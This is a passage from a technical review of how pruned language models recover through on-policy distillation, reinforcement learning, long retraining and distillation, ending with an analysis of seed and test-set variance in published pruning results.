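The next limit is $0.7H+0.3H^{*}$, where $H$ is the current limit and $H^{*}$ is the target, rounded to a multiple of 16 and kept between 1,024 and 2,048. For example, if the current limit is 2,048, 60% of answers loop, and the usable length averages 800 tokens, the target is 920 and the next limit is 1,712. In the actual run, the limit fell to 1,024 while looping was common and later returned to 2,048.

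This rule shortens training but doesn't improve the scores. ShortOPD reached an average generation score of 48.5 in 8.5 hours on eight GPUs. Training with a constant limit of 2,048 tokens reached about 49.6 in 11.1 hours, and training with a constant limit of 8,192 reached 50.2 in 35.9 hours. The recovery therefore comes from on-policy distillation itself, although the paper's introduction also credits the changing limit with better recovery.

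### Recovery after losing a quarter of the layers

The generation score averages eight tests: GSM8K, MATH-500, HumanEval, MBPP, and four sets of open-ended tasks. GPT-5.5 graded the open-ended tasks from 1 to 10, and Zhang and colleagues multiplied those grades by ten, so a model that fails everything still scores 5. They compared ShortOPD with three ways of training on fixed text, each with the same prompts and 710 updates.

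| Training after pruning | 4B average | 4B GSM8K | 4B HumanEval | 8B average | 8B GSM8K | 8B HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unpruned model | 75.2 | 88.1 | 75.0 | 76.1 | 93.1 | 86.6 |
| none | 5.7 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| the dataset's answers | 21.2 | 25.9 | 26.8 | 21.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| answers by the unpruned model | 28.6 | 32.8 | 29.9 | 31.9 | 62.3 | 28.7 |
| the unpruned model's probabilities on the dataset's answers | 30.5 | 29.3 | 29.3 | 30.5 | 58.3 | 26.8 |
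| ShortOPD, one epoch | 48.5 | 62.7 | 43.9 | 42.8 | 75.7 | 40.2 |
| ShortOPD, three epochs | 55.4 | 72.7 | 54.3 | not run | not run | not run |

ShortOPD led on all eight tests and beat the best fixed-text method by 18 points on the 4B model. After three epochs, the 4B model retained 83% of its original GSM8K score and 72% of its HumanEval score. The 8B model recovered less than half of its HumanEval score after one epoch, but its tests used different decoding settings, so the two models' results are not directly comparable.

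Zhang and colleagues also tested versions of both models that reason at length before answering. The 8B version reached 53.7, compared with 35.5 for the best fixed-text method. The 4B version reached 55.5 against 35.1, but it had received 117 updates on math that the fixed-text models did not.

Training on the dataset's fixed answers restored more multiple-choice accuracy than one epoch of ShortOPD. Over four tests, the unpruned 4B model averaged 76.7 and the pruned model 45.7. Training on the dataset's answers raised the pruned model's average to 74.9, while ShortOPD raised it to only 67.6. The model trained on the dataset's answers still scored just 21.2 on generation, despite regaining nearly all its multiple-choice accuracy. Running ShortOPD after that training raised the multiple-choice average to 76.8, but the paper gives no generation scores for the combination.

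On-policy distillation also helped when Zhang and colleagues narrowed the models, whether or not they also removed three layers. Each cell below gives the score after training on the unpruned model's probabilities over fixed text, followed by the score after ShortOPD.

| Model | What went | Average | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | width | 43.7, 51.5 | 47.8, 69.8 | 32.9, 35.4 |
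| | both | 46.2, 55.2 | 55.2, 73.9 | 43.3, 42.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | width | 52.4, 58.9 | 67.1, 78.9 | 50.6, 54.9 |
| | both | 48.7, 56.7 | 59.5, 76.7 | 50.0, 57.9 |

Fixed text worked much better here than on the models that had lost nine layers, and ShortOPD's lead shrank to between 6 and 9 points. Most of the remaining advantage was in arithmetic and open-ended writing. On HumanEval, models trained with ShortOPD solved between one fewer and 13 more of the 164 problems, so there is only weak evidence that code recovery needs the model's own outputs after pruning other than layer removal.

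### Why right-or-wrong rewards failed

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own outputs, but it can use a much simpler reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues tested two common algorithms, PPO and GRPO, on the models with nine layers removed. All the methods used the same 29,585 math and programming prompts, with eight attempts at each.

| Training | 4B GSM8K | 4B HumanEval | 8B GSM8K | 8B HumanEval |
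|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.8 | 0.0 |
| GRPO | 0.9 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| ShortOPD | 58.7 | 41.5 | 76.9 | 40.2 |

GRPO compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same prompt. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its weight in the update is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

When all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so the algorithm sets every weight to zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward then contributes no gradient. The pruned 4B model solved 1.1% of GSM8K before training. At that rate, all eight attempts would fail on 91% of prompts. Nearly half the prompts asked for programs, and the model had solved no programming problems in testing.

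PPO instead compares each reward with a second network's prediction. If every reward is zero, that network soon predicts zero, leaving nothing to learn from. The 8B model's rise to 14.8 on GSM8K suggests that a few successes can start the learning, although its code score did not change. On-policy distillation avoids the problem because even a wrong answer produces a correction at every token where the student and teacher disagree.

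Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, isolated the same barrier in an unpruned model that had to find a path through a network. When the model never sampled a correct path, its reward stayed at zero under all four reinforcement learning methods tested, including three designed to cope with rare rewards. Adding suitable smaller networks to the training data solved the problem without changing the algorithm. A pruned model might likewise be able to start from single-step sums, but Zhang and colleagues didn't try easier prompts.

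Their result therefore applies to reinforcement learning that starts from a model that almost never succeeds. When *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* applied rewards after recovery fine-tuning on fixed text, GSM8K scores did rise.

### Abilities missing from the prompts stay missing

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the 4B recovery with one kind of prompt removed at a time. They replaced the removed prompts with more of the other two kinds, so every run had the same number of prompts and 710 updates. The last four columns are GPT-5.5's grades.

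| Prompts | Average | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP | Alpaca | QA | Summaries | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all three kinds | 48.5 | 62.7 | 42.0 | 43.9 | 49.8 | 4.68 | 2.04 | 7.94 | 4.28 |
| no code | 35.0 | 58.5 | 33.4 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 4.47 | 2.15 | 7.88 | 3.99 |
| no math | 30.5 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 28.7 | 43.2 | 3.96 | 1.73 | 7.19 | 2.94 |
| no general instructions | 39.0 | 54.2 | 28.8 | 48.2 | 50.2 | 3.01 | 1.51 | 5.41 | 3.15 |

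Trained without code prompts, the model solved 1 of 164 HumanEval problems, although it solved 58.5% of the arithmetic problems and wrote summaries almost as good as the fully trained model's. Relearning to write coherently and stop on time was evidently not enough to restore its ability to program. Some of the failures could be programs in a form the grader couldn't run, and checking the failed answers would show how many.

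Transfer between abilities was uneven. Removing math prompts led the model to solve 25 fewer HumanEval problems, while removing code prompts lowered its GSM8K score by only four points. Removing general instructions hurt math and open-ended writing but slightly improved code, perhaps because the model saw more code prompts.

On-policy distillation is a poor candidate for a general repair because it restores only the abilities its prompts exercise, plus some related ones. The unpruned model still has every ability, but its probabilities correct only the kinds of text the pruned model writes during training. An ability that appears in neither the prompts nor the tests, such as translation into a less common language, could stay damaged without anyone noticing.

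It is also unclear whether training restores access to abilities the pruned model kept or teaches them again. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that on-policy distillation made small models more likely to sample correct answers to competition problems, but did not expand the set of problems they could solve at all. Zhang and colleagues' evidence that correct answers survive pruning came from a model missing four layers, while the recovery trials removed nine. Repeatedly sampling the model missing nine layers, before and after recovery, would show whether the same limit holds for pruned models.

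### Compute, seeds and later trials

ShortOPD and the fixed-text methods had the same number of updates, but ShortOPD used far more training text. Each update used 64 prompts, with eight answers per prompt for ShortOPD and one for the fixed-text methods. Over 710 updates, ShortOPD used about 364,000 answers and the fixed-text methods about 45,000. Generating ShortOPD's answers also took time. A fairer test would give fixed-text training the same number of hours, or eight different answers per prompt. More fixed text had already improved arithmetic in other pruned Qwen models, so part of ShortOPD's 18-point lead may come from the larger amount of training.

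Zhang and colleagues report no repeated seeds or error bars. Their separate run on only math and code prompts reached 58.7 on GSM8K and 41.5 on HumanEval, close to the main run's 62.7 and 43.9, so the main run's scores are unlikely to be luck. Small differences, such as those on HumanEval after width pruning, remain uncertain. All their models come from the Qwen3 family. Salim and colleagues saw almost no arithmetic recovery in a pruned Llama model trained partly on its own outputs, but they trained it too lightly for the result to count as a failed replication.

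*ReCal* is the closest to a follow-up, although it also uses Qwen3. The researchers pruned neurons containing a quarter of the parameters, trained the pruned model on the unpruned model's answers, and then ran 200 updates of on-policy distillation. This second stage raised the average over six tests by only 0.5 to 6.5 points. When they pruned the 8B model using the Wanda score, accuracy on AIME competition problems rose from 2.2% to 36.8% after the first stage and to 41.7% after the second, compared with 61.4% for the unpruned model. In another case, about 77% of the AIME answers still reached the length limit after both stages.

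Choosing different neurons helped at least as much as the on-policy stage. *ReCal* calibrated on the unpruned model's answers and gave more weight to tokens whose predictions a trial pruning had damaged most, which raised the final AIME score to 48.5%. The smaller on-policy gains are consistent with Zhang and colleagues' results, because *ReCal* measured what the method adds after fixed-text training, with fewer updates and a lower learning rate. They suggest that fixed-text training can recover much of the lost performance before the on-policy stage begins.

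Li, Wang and colleagues found a case where on-policy distillation does harm, in experiments on Qwen2.5 agents with three seeds. With 80% of the neurons removed from a 7B agent, they compared three kinds of training on WebShop and on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. On ALFWorld, training on fixed responses gave 76% success, but letting the pruned agent play whole games gave only 50%. Its mistakes led to situations that the original agent rarely met, where the original's probabilities were a less reliable guide. Starting each response from a situation in the original agent's recorded games brought success back to 76%. On WebShop, where tasks take about half as many steps, both on-policy versions reached about 62%, compared with 60% for fixed responses.

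Several other methods from 2026 try to reduce the compute needed to train on a model's own outputs. *Less is More* stops each answer after 50 to 200 tokens, far below ShortOPD's minimum of 1,024. *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (2026) stops answers at random points and gives later tokens more weight to make up for the missing ones. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) samples answers from the starting model once and never refreshes them. This would be risky for a model missing nine layers, because most of its first answers end in loops. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026), which repairs models damaged by storing their weights at very low precision, starts with fixed text because the damaged model's first outputs are not worth sampling.

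## Long retraining and released pruned models

A short recovery run usually restores more of a pruned model's multiple-choice accuracy than of its arithmetic or coding ability. The remaining loss could be permanent, or the run could have been too short. Salim and colleagues used 1.5 million tokens of recovery text, while companies that release pruned models train them on tens or hundreds of billions.

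Sheared LLaMA (2023), by Xia and colleagues, was an early example of this longer training. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, describe how it chooses what to remove. Every layer, attention head, neuron and residual-stream dimension has a mask, a number that multiplies its output. Training adjusts the masks $z$ and the weights $\theta$ together to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta\odot z)+\sum_c\left[\lambda_c\,(s_c-s_c^{*})+\phi_c\,(s_c-s_c^{*})^2\right],$$

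where $s_c$ is the number of units of kind $c$ that the masks currently keep and $s_c^{*}$ is the target number. The first term is the usual prediction loss, and the others push the model toward the target size. The weights can adapt while the masks close, and a long run of ordinary training follows.

For NVIDIA's Minitron models (2024), Muralidharan and colleagues used a simpler pruning method, removing the units with the smallest outputs in one step. They then distilled the original model into the pruned one. They recommended width pruning over depth pruning for models of up to 15 billion parameters.

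### Starting from a perplexity of 24,686

Xu and colleagues tested whether pruning a large model produces a better small model than training the small one from scratch. To make the comparison fair, they had to count the large model's own training, so they trained an 8-billion-parameter model with Llama 3.1's architecture on 200 billion tokens of web text. They then pruned it to about 4.5 billion parameters and trained the result on 50 billion new tokens, using ordinary next-token prediction without distillation.

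They tried four structured pruning methods. Minitron's depth version removed 16 neighboring layers, and its width version narrowed the residual stream and the feed-forward blocks. FLAP removed neurons and attention heads, preferentially those whose inputs varied little. The fourth method was Sheared LLaMA. For comparison, they trained models of the same shapes from random weights, on either the same 50 billion tokens or all 250 billion.

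The accuracy columns average eight multiple-choice tests, on which the unpruned model scored 68.6.

| Method | C4 perplexity after pruning | Accuracy after pruning | Accuracy after 50 billion tokens | From scratch, 50 billion | From scratch, 250 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron, depth | 504 | 41.5 | 64.4 | 60.7 | 66.2 |
| Minitron, width | 24,686 | 33.5 | 66.3 | 59.9 | 67.5 |
| FLAP | 128 | 48.6 | 66.5 | 57.7 | 65.1 |
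| Sheared LLaMA | 20 | 63.3 | 65.9 | 58.4 | 65.3 |

Before retraining, the width-pruned Minitron model looked unusable. For comparison, choosing tokens uniformly from the whole vocabulary would give a perplexity of 128,256, and guessing would average about 34% accuracy on the eight tests. After retraining on 50 billion tokens, the model's accuracy was within 0.2 points of the best structured method and slightly above that of Sheared LLaMA, which had started from a perplexity of 20.

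Perplexity straight after pruning is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will do after long retraining. The method with the lower perplexity at first could even end up worse. When Xu and colleagues pruned Meta's released Llama 3.1 8B instead, the width-pruned Minitron model started with a C4 perplexity of 411 and the FLAP model with 85. After retraining on 50 billion tokens, Minitron had the lower perplexity, at 12.95 against 13.43.

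Xu and colleagues suggest that keeping the dimensions with the largest activations left the residual stream badly conditioned. Such a fault can distort every prediction but still be easy to correct with training. The width-pruned model reached about 63% accuracy after 10 billion tokens. But that is thousands of times more tokens than Salim and colleagues used, so initial perplexity may still matter in short recovery runs.

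The comparison with random weights is more informative. Right after pruning, the width-pruned model did no better than guessing, but after the same 50 billion tokens of training it finished 6.4 points ahead of the model that started from random weights. The pruned weights must have held something useful that didn't show up in perplexity or accuracy. The same may be true of a pruned model that scores zero on GSM8K, but Xu and colleagues didn't test arithmetic.

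### Pruning or training from scratch?

When pruned models and models trained from scratch each got 50 billion training tokens, the pruned models did better under all four methods, by 3.7 to 8.8 points. Xu and colleagues then trained the from-scratch models on the full 250 billion tokens. They conclude that this is enough to match structured pruning, and that only unstructured pruning keeps an advantage.

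The results for structured pruning are mixed. The longer run from scratch beat the two Minitron models by 1.8 and 1.2 points but lost to FLAP by 1.4 and to Sheared LLaMA by 0.6. FLAP's lead over the from-scratch run was larger than that of any unstructured method tested. Because the margins are small and each setting had only one training run, the evidence for a real difference between structured and unstructured pruning is weak.

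The effect of heavier pruning also depends on the method. When Xu and colleagues pruned about 81% of parameters, their highest ratio, the width-pruned model still led the model trained from scratch by 5.1 points. They report that the advantage of pruning nearly vanishes at this ratio, but that is true only of depth pruning, which left two of the 32 layers.

Someone who downloads an open model doesn't pay for its training, so for most people the 250-billion-token comparison is also the wrong one. After 500 billion tokens of retraining, the width-pruned model made from Meta's Llama was still 3.6 points ahead of the same architecture trained from scratch on 500 billion tokens. Anyone who already has a good large model can save a lot of training by pruning it.

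These results cover only perplexity and multiple-choice accuracy. None of the eight tests requires the model to work through an arithmetic problem or write a program, so the study can't show whether long retraining restores those abilities or whether a small model trained from scratch would learn them better. The study also doesn't test distillation, which NVIDIA uses for its released models.

### More trainable weights, little arithmetic

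Another possibility is that recovery methods train too few weights to replace what pruning removed. *Train Overcomplete, Deploy Compact* (Oh, Lee and Ryu, 2026) tested this with OverRep. After a run of layers is removed, this method trains two of the remaining layers to reproduce the residual stream as it was after the last removed layer.

During training, OverRep replaces a weight matrix $P$ with a larger combination, $D(P+W)$. At first $W$ is zero and $D$ is the identity matrix, so nothing changes. A nonlinear function between $D$ and $P+W$ adds flexibility for part of the training, then fades out. The three matrices can then merge into one:

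$$\hat{P}=D(P+W).$$

The extra weights do not make the final model larger. On Llama 3.2 3B, OverRep trained 650 million weights, compared with 16.5 million for LoRA.

The next table shows results after removing 25% of the parameters, which meant removing nine of Llama's 32 layers and ten of Qwen's 36. MathQA, one of the ten multiple-choice tests, consists of math problems with five options each. In CoQA, the model writes short answers to questions about a passage.

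| Model | Recovery | Ten multiple-choice tests | MathQA | GSM8K | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | unpruned | 63.7 | 39.7 | 49.5 | 79.3 |
| | LoRA | 53.5 | 28.1 | 14.8 | 44.8 |
| | OverRep | 58.2 | 29.2 | 9.9 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | unpruned | 66.6 | 54.2 | 85.4 | 84.4 |
| | LoRA | 53.2 | 31.0 | 5.8 | 36.2 |
| | OverRep | 53.7 | 29.1 | 2.4 | 56.5 |

With OverRep, Llama retained 91% of its multiple-choice average but 20% of its GSM8K score, while Qwen retained 81% of its multiple-choice average and 3% of its GSM8K score. LoRA gave higher GSM8K scores than OverRep for both models, and a LoRA variant reached 18.9 on Llama.

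Oh and colleagues call the multiple-choice tests "reasoning" and average GSM8K with CoQA and a general-knowledge test. OverRep beats LoRA on that average almost entirely because of CoQA, where the passage usually contains the answer. The low GSM8K scores may not be due only to the difficulty of writing out a solution, since Qwen with OverRep kept just 27% of its margin above guessing on MathQA, where it only had to rank the options.

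The number of trainable weights doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to recovery. When Oh and colleagues enlarged LoRA to 650 million weights on the 3B model, retention fell from 85% to 79% on multiple choice and stayed at about 35% on the written tests. Changing the training target helped more. Distillation from the original model brought written-test retention to 58%, compared with 47% for ordinary OverRep, and combining the two brought it to 61%. These figures average GSM8K with the two easier tests, so they may be a poor measure of arithmetic.

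The experiments don't test long retraining either. OverRep went through the same 120,000 passages 20 times, which makes about 123 million different tokens.

### Two ways to halve Llama

NVIDIA's work on Llama 3.1 8B comes closer to answering the question because it combines long retraining with arithmetic and code tests. In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) pruned the model in two ways, each leaving 4.5 billion parameters. The width-pruned version has a residual stream of 3,072 entries, down from 4,096, and 9,216 neurons per layer, down from 14,336. The depth-pruned version has 16 of the original 32 layers. It is usually labelled "50% pruned", which refers to its layers, but it lost about 44% of its parameters.

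NVIDIA didn't have Meta's training data for Llama, so Sreenivas and colleagues first fine-tuned the original model on about 100 billion tokens of NVIDIA's data, a step they call teacher correction. They then distilled the corrected model into the pruned models on 94 billion tokens. This is far more training than LoRA on one graphics card, but only 0.6% of the 15 trillion tokens used to train the original.

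Sreenivas and colleagues later put both models through alignment, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They trained the models first on worked math and code examples, then on general instructions, and finally with two rounds of preference optimization, which trains a model to favor better answers over worse ones.

| Stage | Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Width-pruned | Depth-pruned |
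|---|---|---|---|---|
| before alignment | MMLU | 65.3 | 60.5 | 58.7 |
| | GSM8K | 48.6 | 41.2 | 16.8 |
| | MBPP | 42.3 | 32.4 | 30.7 |
| after alignment | MMLU | 69.4 | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| | GSM8K | 83.8 | 79.8 | 71.1 |
| | HumanEval | 72.6 | 47.0 | 42.7 |
| | MBPP | 72.8 | 65.1 | 60.3 |
| | IFEval | 80.4 | 79.5 | 66.8 |

Before alignment, the width-pruned model kept 85% of its GSM8K score and 88% of its margin above chance on MMLU, so the usual gap between arithmetic and multiple choice had almost closed. The depth-pruned model kept 84% of its MMLU margin but only 35% of its GSM8K score. Both models had the same size, teacher and amount of training, so the difference probably comes from what Sreenivas and colleagues removed.

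The loss in arithmetic may come from the choice of layers rather than from depth pruning in general. Sreenivas and colleagues chose which layers to remove by testing the shortened models on WinoGrande, one of the commonsense tasks. There was no particular reason for this method to protect arithmetic, and removing a different set of 16 layers might have preserved more of it.

Depth pruning does have an advantage in speed. The depth-pruned model ran 2.7 times as fast as the original on average, compared with 1.8 times for the width-pruned one.

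### The depth-pruned checkpoint

The depth-pruned model that NVIDIA released had been distilled but not aligned. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* fine-tuned it on Dolci prompts with answers written by an unpruned model, as it had done with its own pruned models. The NVIDIA model then scored 23.9% on GSM8K and 15.3% on MBPP+.

The pruned model also got only 13% of sums with a one-digit answer right, compared with 58% for the original Llama. Picking a digit at random would get about 10%. The researchers report that neither the 94 billion tokens of distillation nor their own fine-tuning restored this ability. They take this as a sign that short training was not the only cause of the arithmetic damage in their smaller experiments.

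They report GSM8K retention of 49%, which is consistent with using the original Llama's score before alignment, 48.6%, as the baseline. Retention would be 30% against the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 79.3% in their own tests. Neither baseline is ideal, because the first model had no instruction training and the second had far more than the pruned model.

NVIDIA aligned the same distilled 16-layer model with math, code, instruction and preference training, which raised its GSM8K score from 23.9% to 71.1%. This makes it hard to call the damage permanent. Running the one-digit test on the aligned model would help show how much of the improvement comes from better calculation.

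Code recovered less well than arithmetic. After alignment, the width-pruned model had 95% of Llama's GSM8K score but only 65% of its HumanEval score. Meta and NVIDIA aligned their models differently, which could explain part of the gap. But a larger pruned model, with 8.4 billion parameters, scored 71.3% on HumanEval after alignment with NVIDIA's recipe, so the recipe doesn't prevent good coding. The smaller models' weaker coding could be due to their size, heavier pruning or shorter retraining.

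The released Minitron lost twice the share of its layers that the other models in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* did. NVIDIA also chose those layers by a different rule and retrained the model on different data, so this single checkpoint can't show which of these differences caused its weakness. The researchers acknowledge the differences and treat the result only as suggestive.

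Pruning may not be the cause of the low score. A 16-layer network has fewer steps to process each token and might be weak at arithmetic however it was trained. Small models that were never pruned can score as low. Sreenivas and colleagues list Gemma 2 2B at 23.9% on GSM8K before alignment. Training a 16-layer model from random weights on the same 94 billion tokens would help separate the effect of its architecture from that of pruning.

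NVIDIA also released the pre-alignment version of the width-pruned model, so researchers could run an experiment that needs fewer resources by giving it the same fine-tuning and one-digit test as the depth-pruned model. If it did much better, the amount of retraining could not explain the depth-pruned model's failure.

### Pruned models that match their originals

A model that is pruned less and retrained for longer can return to its original level. Sreenivas and colleagues pruned the width of Mistral NeMo 12B, reducing it from 12.2 to 8.4 billion parameters, and retrained it by distillation on 380 billion tokens. Before alignment, the pruned model scored higher than the original on GSM8K (58.5% against 56.4%), MBPP (43.8% against 42.6%) and HumanEval (36.2% against 23.8%).

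Part of that recovery may be new learning from NVIDIA's data, so it is better to compare the pruned model with the original after teacher correction. The corrected original scored 55.7% on GSM8K, still below the pruned model, but its 47.9% on MBPP was higher. The comparison is slightly uneven because the corrected original had seen only about a quarter as much of the new data as the pruned model. Still, arithmetic and coding ability can survive the removal of almost a third of a model's parameters if the retraining is long enough.

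Newer work applies the same approach to much larger models. In *AutoCompress*, Liang, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2026), a team that includes several of Minitron's creators, cut NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super from 120 to 74 billion parameters so that it could run on a single B200 graphics card. After distillation, the smaller model kept 95% of the original's average score over eight benchmarks, including math and coding tests.

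Their method searches for the best model shape under a limit on memory or running time, because models with the same number of parameters can differ in speed. In one example, two models each had 3.61 billion parameters, but the narrower, deeper one took 35% longer to respond. The search can give each layer a different width. For a game character that had to answer within 750 milliseconds, it could also remove whole layers.

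Liang and colleagues compared this with a version of Minitron that kept every layer and gave all layers the same width. Their method scored 6.6 points higher on average for the game character, 2.4 points higher for a coding assistant on a home computer, and 0.6 points higher for a data center. The largest gain came in the only case where the search could remove layers, so mixing depth and width pruning may be best when speed matters most. The uneven widths could also explain the gain.

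The 74-billion-parameter model's average fell by only 2.85 points, but a 23-point drop in one score, such as competition math, would have the same effect on the average if the other seven scores did not change.

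## How much the results change between seeds, calibration samples and test questions

Most published scores for pruned models come from a single run, with one calibration sample, one round of recovery training and one test. A second run would give a somewhat different score. That difference hardly matters when a model's GSM8K score falls from 49% to 15%, but it could reverse the ranking of two methods that are two points apart.

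### What can change from run to run

Four things can change a pruned model's score even if the method stays the same. A different calibration sample gives slightly different importance scores, so pruning removes different units. A different training seed changes the order of the recovery data and the random initial values of LoRA's matrices. When the model samples its answers, a different decoding seed gives different answers. A different set of test questions of the same kind may be easier or harder for the model.

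A paper that reports "three seeds" usually varies only one or two sources of randomness, and almost never the test questions. If researchers prune once and fine-tune three times, the spread in their results doesn't include variation from the calibration sample. If they only sample new answers from one finished model, it doesn't include variation from calibration, pruning or training. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* used two seeds, but only for its random-pruning baseline, where the seed determines which neurons are removed.

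Greedy decoding removes the randomness of sampling, so testing the same model twice should give the same score. Repeating the fine-tuning may still change the score.

### The error from a finite test set

Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of solving a randomly chosen problem of a certain kind. Its score on $n$ such problems then has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

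If a model solves about half of HumanEval's 164 problems, the standard error of its score is $\sqrt{0.25/164} \approx 0.039$, or 3.9 points. At the same accuracy on GSM8K's 1,319 problems, the standard error is 1.4 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction.

| Benchmark | Problems | Standard error near 50% | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 30 | 9.1 points | ±18 |
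| HumanEval | 164 | 3.9 | ±7.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 2.2 | ±4.4 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1.4 | ±2.7 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.5 | ±1.0 |

After fine-tuning, the 1.5B code model in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* solved 80 HumanEval problems with 5% of its neurons removed, 83 with 10% removed and 84 with 15% removed. The paper concludes that moderately pruned models can sometimes surpass lightly pruned ones. But the largest gap is four problems, or 2.4 percentage points, which is less than half the standard error of the difference between two such scores (about 5.5 points).

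That calculation treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of problems, but both models attempted the same ones. A more sensitive test uses only the problems that one model solved and the other didn't. In the best case for the paper's conclusion, the 15% model solved everything the 5% model did and four more. If either model were equally likely to be the one that solved each of those four problems, the same model would solve all four an eighth of the time. So no pattern of answers could make this gap convincing. Without pairing the models' answers to each problem, detecting a true difference of 2.4 points with 80% probability would take about 6,600 problems.

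The same test can provide evidence of a modest gain if researchers publish the results for each problem. Jha's repaired mixture-of-experts model solved 43 coding problems that the pruned version had failed, and failed 24 that the pruned version had solved. If the repair had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time.

Sampling several answers per problem reduces only part of the error. With $k$ answers to each of $n$ problems, the variance of the score is

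$$\frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{between}}+\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{k}\right),$$

where $V_{\text{between}}$ measures how much the chance of success differs between problems, and $V_{\text{within}}$ is the average variance of a single attempt at one problem. Suppose a model solves half of HumanEval's problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Going from one answer per problem to 20 lowers the standard error only from 3.9 to 3.2 points. If researchers repeat the 20-answer test with new decoding seeds, though, the scores will differ by only about half a point. That small spread says little about how the model would do on 164 new problems.

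### P-values without repeated runs

Salim and colleagues trained each configuration once, with a fixed seed, and calculated p-values by comparing configurations. They compared pruning before distillation with pruning after it in 45 matched pairs, one for each combination of three calibration texts, three recovery texts and five pruning ratios. Pruning first did better in 31 of the 45, by an average of 0.9 points (p < 0.001).

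A p-value like this accounts for luck that differs from pair to pair, including the luck of a single training run, but not for luck that many pairs share. All 45 pairs used the same test questions, and the 45 models distilled first were probably made from only three distilled models, one for each recovery text. Treating the pairs as independent therefore makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

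The full results contain a possible example. About three-quarters of the total advantage came from the 15 pairs calibrated on a mixture of book text and GSM8K problems, where the lead for pruning first was 2.0 points. For the other 30 pairs, the lead was 0.3 points, with a p-value of 0.22. With the mixture as calibration text and a pruning ratio of 0.2, the average over MMLU and the two ARC sets was 45.9 after pruning alone, and 49.8, 49.1 and 48.7 after recovery on three different texts. With either of the other calibration texts at that ratio, recovery changed this average by at most 1.5 points.

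Recovery probably did not cause the jump of about three points, because the jump barely depends on the recovery text. The models that went on to distillation may have been pruned with a different, better draw of the mixed calibration text. If so, all 15 pairs reflect the same lucky draw. The jump would also make recovery look more beneficial than it is, because the models pruned with mixed text account for about 60% of the one-point average gain from training on Alpaca. Pruning again with several draws of the mixture would show whether the draw explains the jump.

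### Three seeds of GPrune-LLM

*GPrune-LLM* (Liu, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) repeated its whole pruning procedure with three seeds. Its method groups neurons partly by how much their importance ranks change between two calibration texts, then ranks neurons within each group. The paper compared this method with FANG, an earlier one that groups neurons by the kind of text they process. Both methods removed half of Llama 2 7B, without fine-tuning. The scores are averages over the seven commonsense tasks.

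| Seed | FANG | GPrune-LLM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.71 | 47.22 | 1.51 |
| 1 | 44.88 | 45.65 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 45.50 | 46.60 | 1.10 |
| mean | 45.36 | 46.49 | 1.13 |
| standard deviation, as published | 0.35 | 0.64 | not given |
| standard deviation, dividing by $n-1$ | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.37 |

The published standard deviations are calculated by dividing the sum of squared deviations by the number of runs, $n$, and taking the square root. This correctly describes the spread of these three runs, but it underestimates how much additional runs would vary, because the runs lie closer to their own mean than to the true mean. Dividing by $n-1$ instead corrects the variance for this and, with three runs, makes the standard deviation 22% larger.

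The gain of 1.13 points is distinguishable from zero in a paired comparison of the runs, but not in an unpaired one, which treats them as two separate groups of three. Assuming the two methods vary equally, the unpaired difference has a standard error of 0.52. With so few runs, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78, so the interval goes from −0.3 to 2.6 and includes zero. The paired comparison uses the three differences in the last column. Their mean has a standard error of $0.37/\sqrt{3} = 0.21$, and the multiplier is 4.30, so the interval goes from 0.2 to 2.0.

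Pairing scores by seed helps when a given seed raises or lowers the scores of both methods. If seed 1 draws the same unhelpful calibration passages for both, subtracting one score from the other removes the shared effect. Both methods did best with seed 0 and worst with seed 1, which fits this explanation. But this is weak evidence, because two unrelated lists of three numbers have the same order one time in six. If the two programs use the same seed to draw different passages, there is no shared effect to remove. A paired interval is still valid, but it will usually be wider than necessary.

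Calculating both the paired and unpaired intervals and reporting the better one isn't legitimate. Liu and colleagues also measured perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text. Their method lowered it by 24.5, 8.9 and 13.9 with the three seeds, an average of 15.8. Unlike for accuracy, the paired interval (−4 to 35) includes zero and the unpaired one (0.3 to 31) just excludes it. Someone free to choose the interval after seeing the results could therefore call both the accuracy gain and the perplexity gain significant. The unpaired perplexity result is doubtful in any case, because one method's perplexity varied four times as much as the other's.

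The paper's main results for this setting come from seed 0, which gave the largest gap on both measures. Seed 0 may be the default, but the accuracy gain in the main table is a third larger than the average over three seeds. Some of the other differences the paper reports are smaller than the variation between seeds. For example, adding neuron grouping to an earlier version of the method raised the average by 0.26 points, apparently in a single run.

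The three seeds also share the same test questions. For a model at this level, the limited size of the seven test sets adds a standard error of about 0.5 points to the average. OpenBookQA, with 500 questions, contributes the most to this error.

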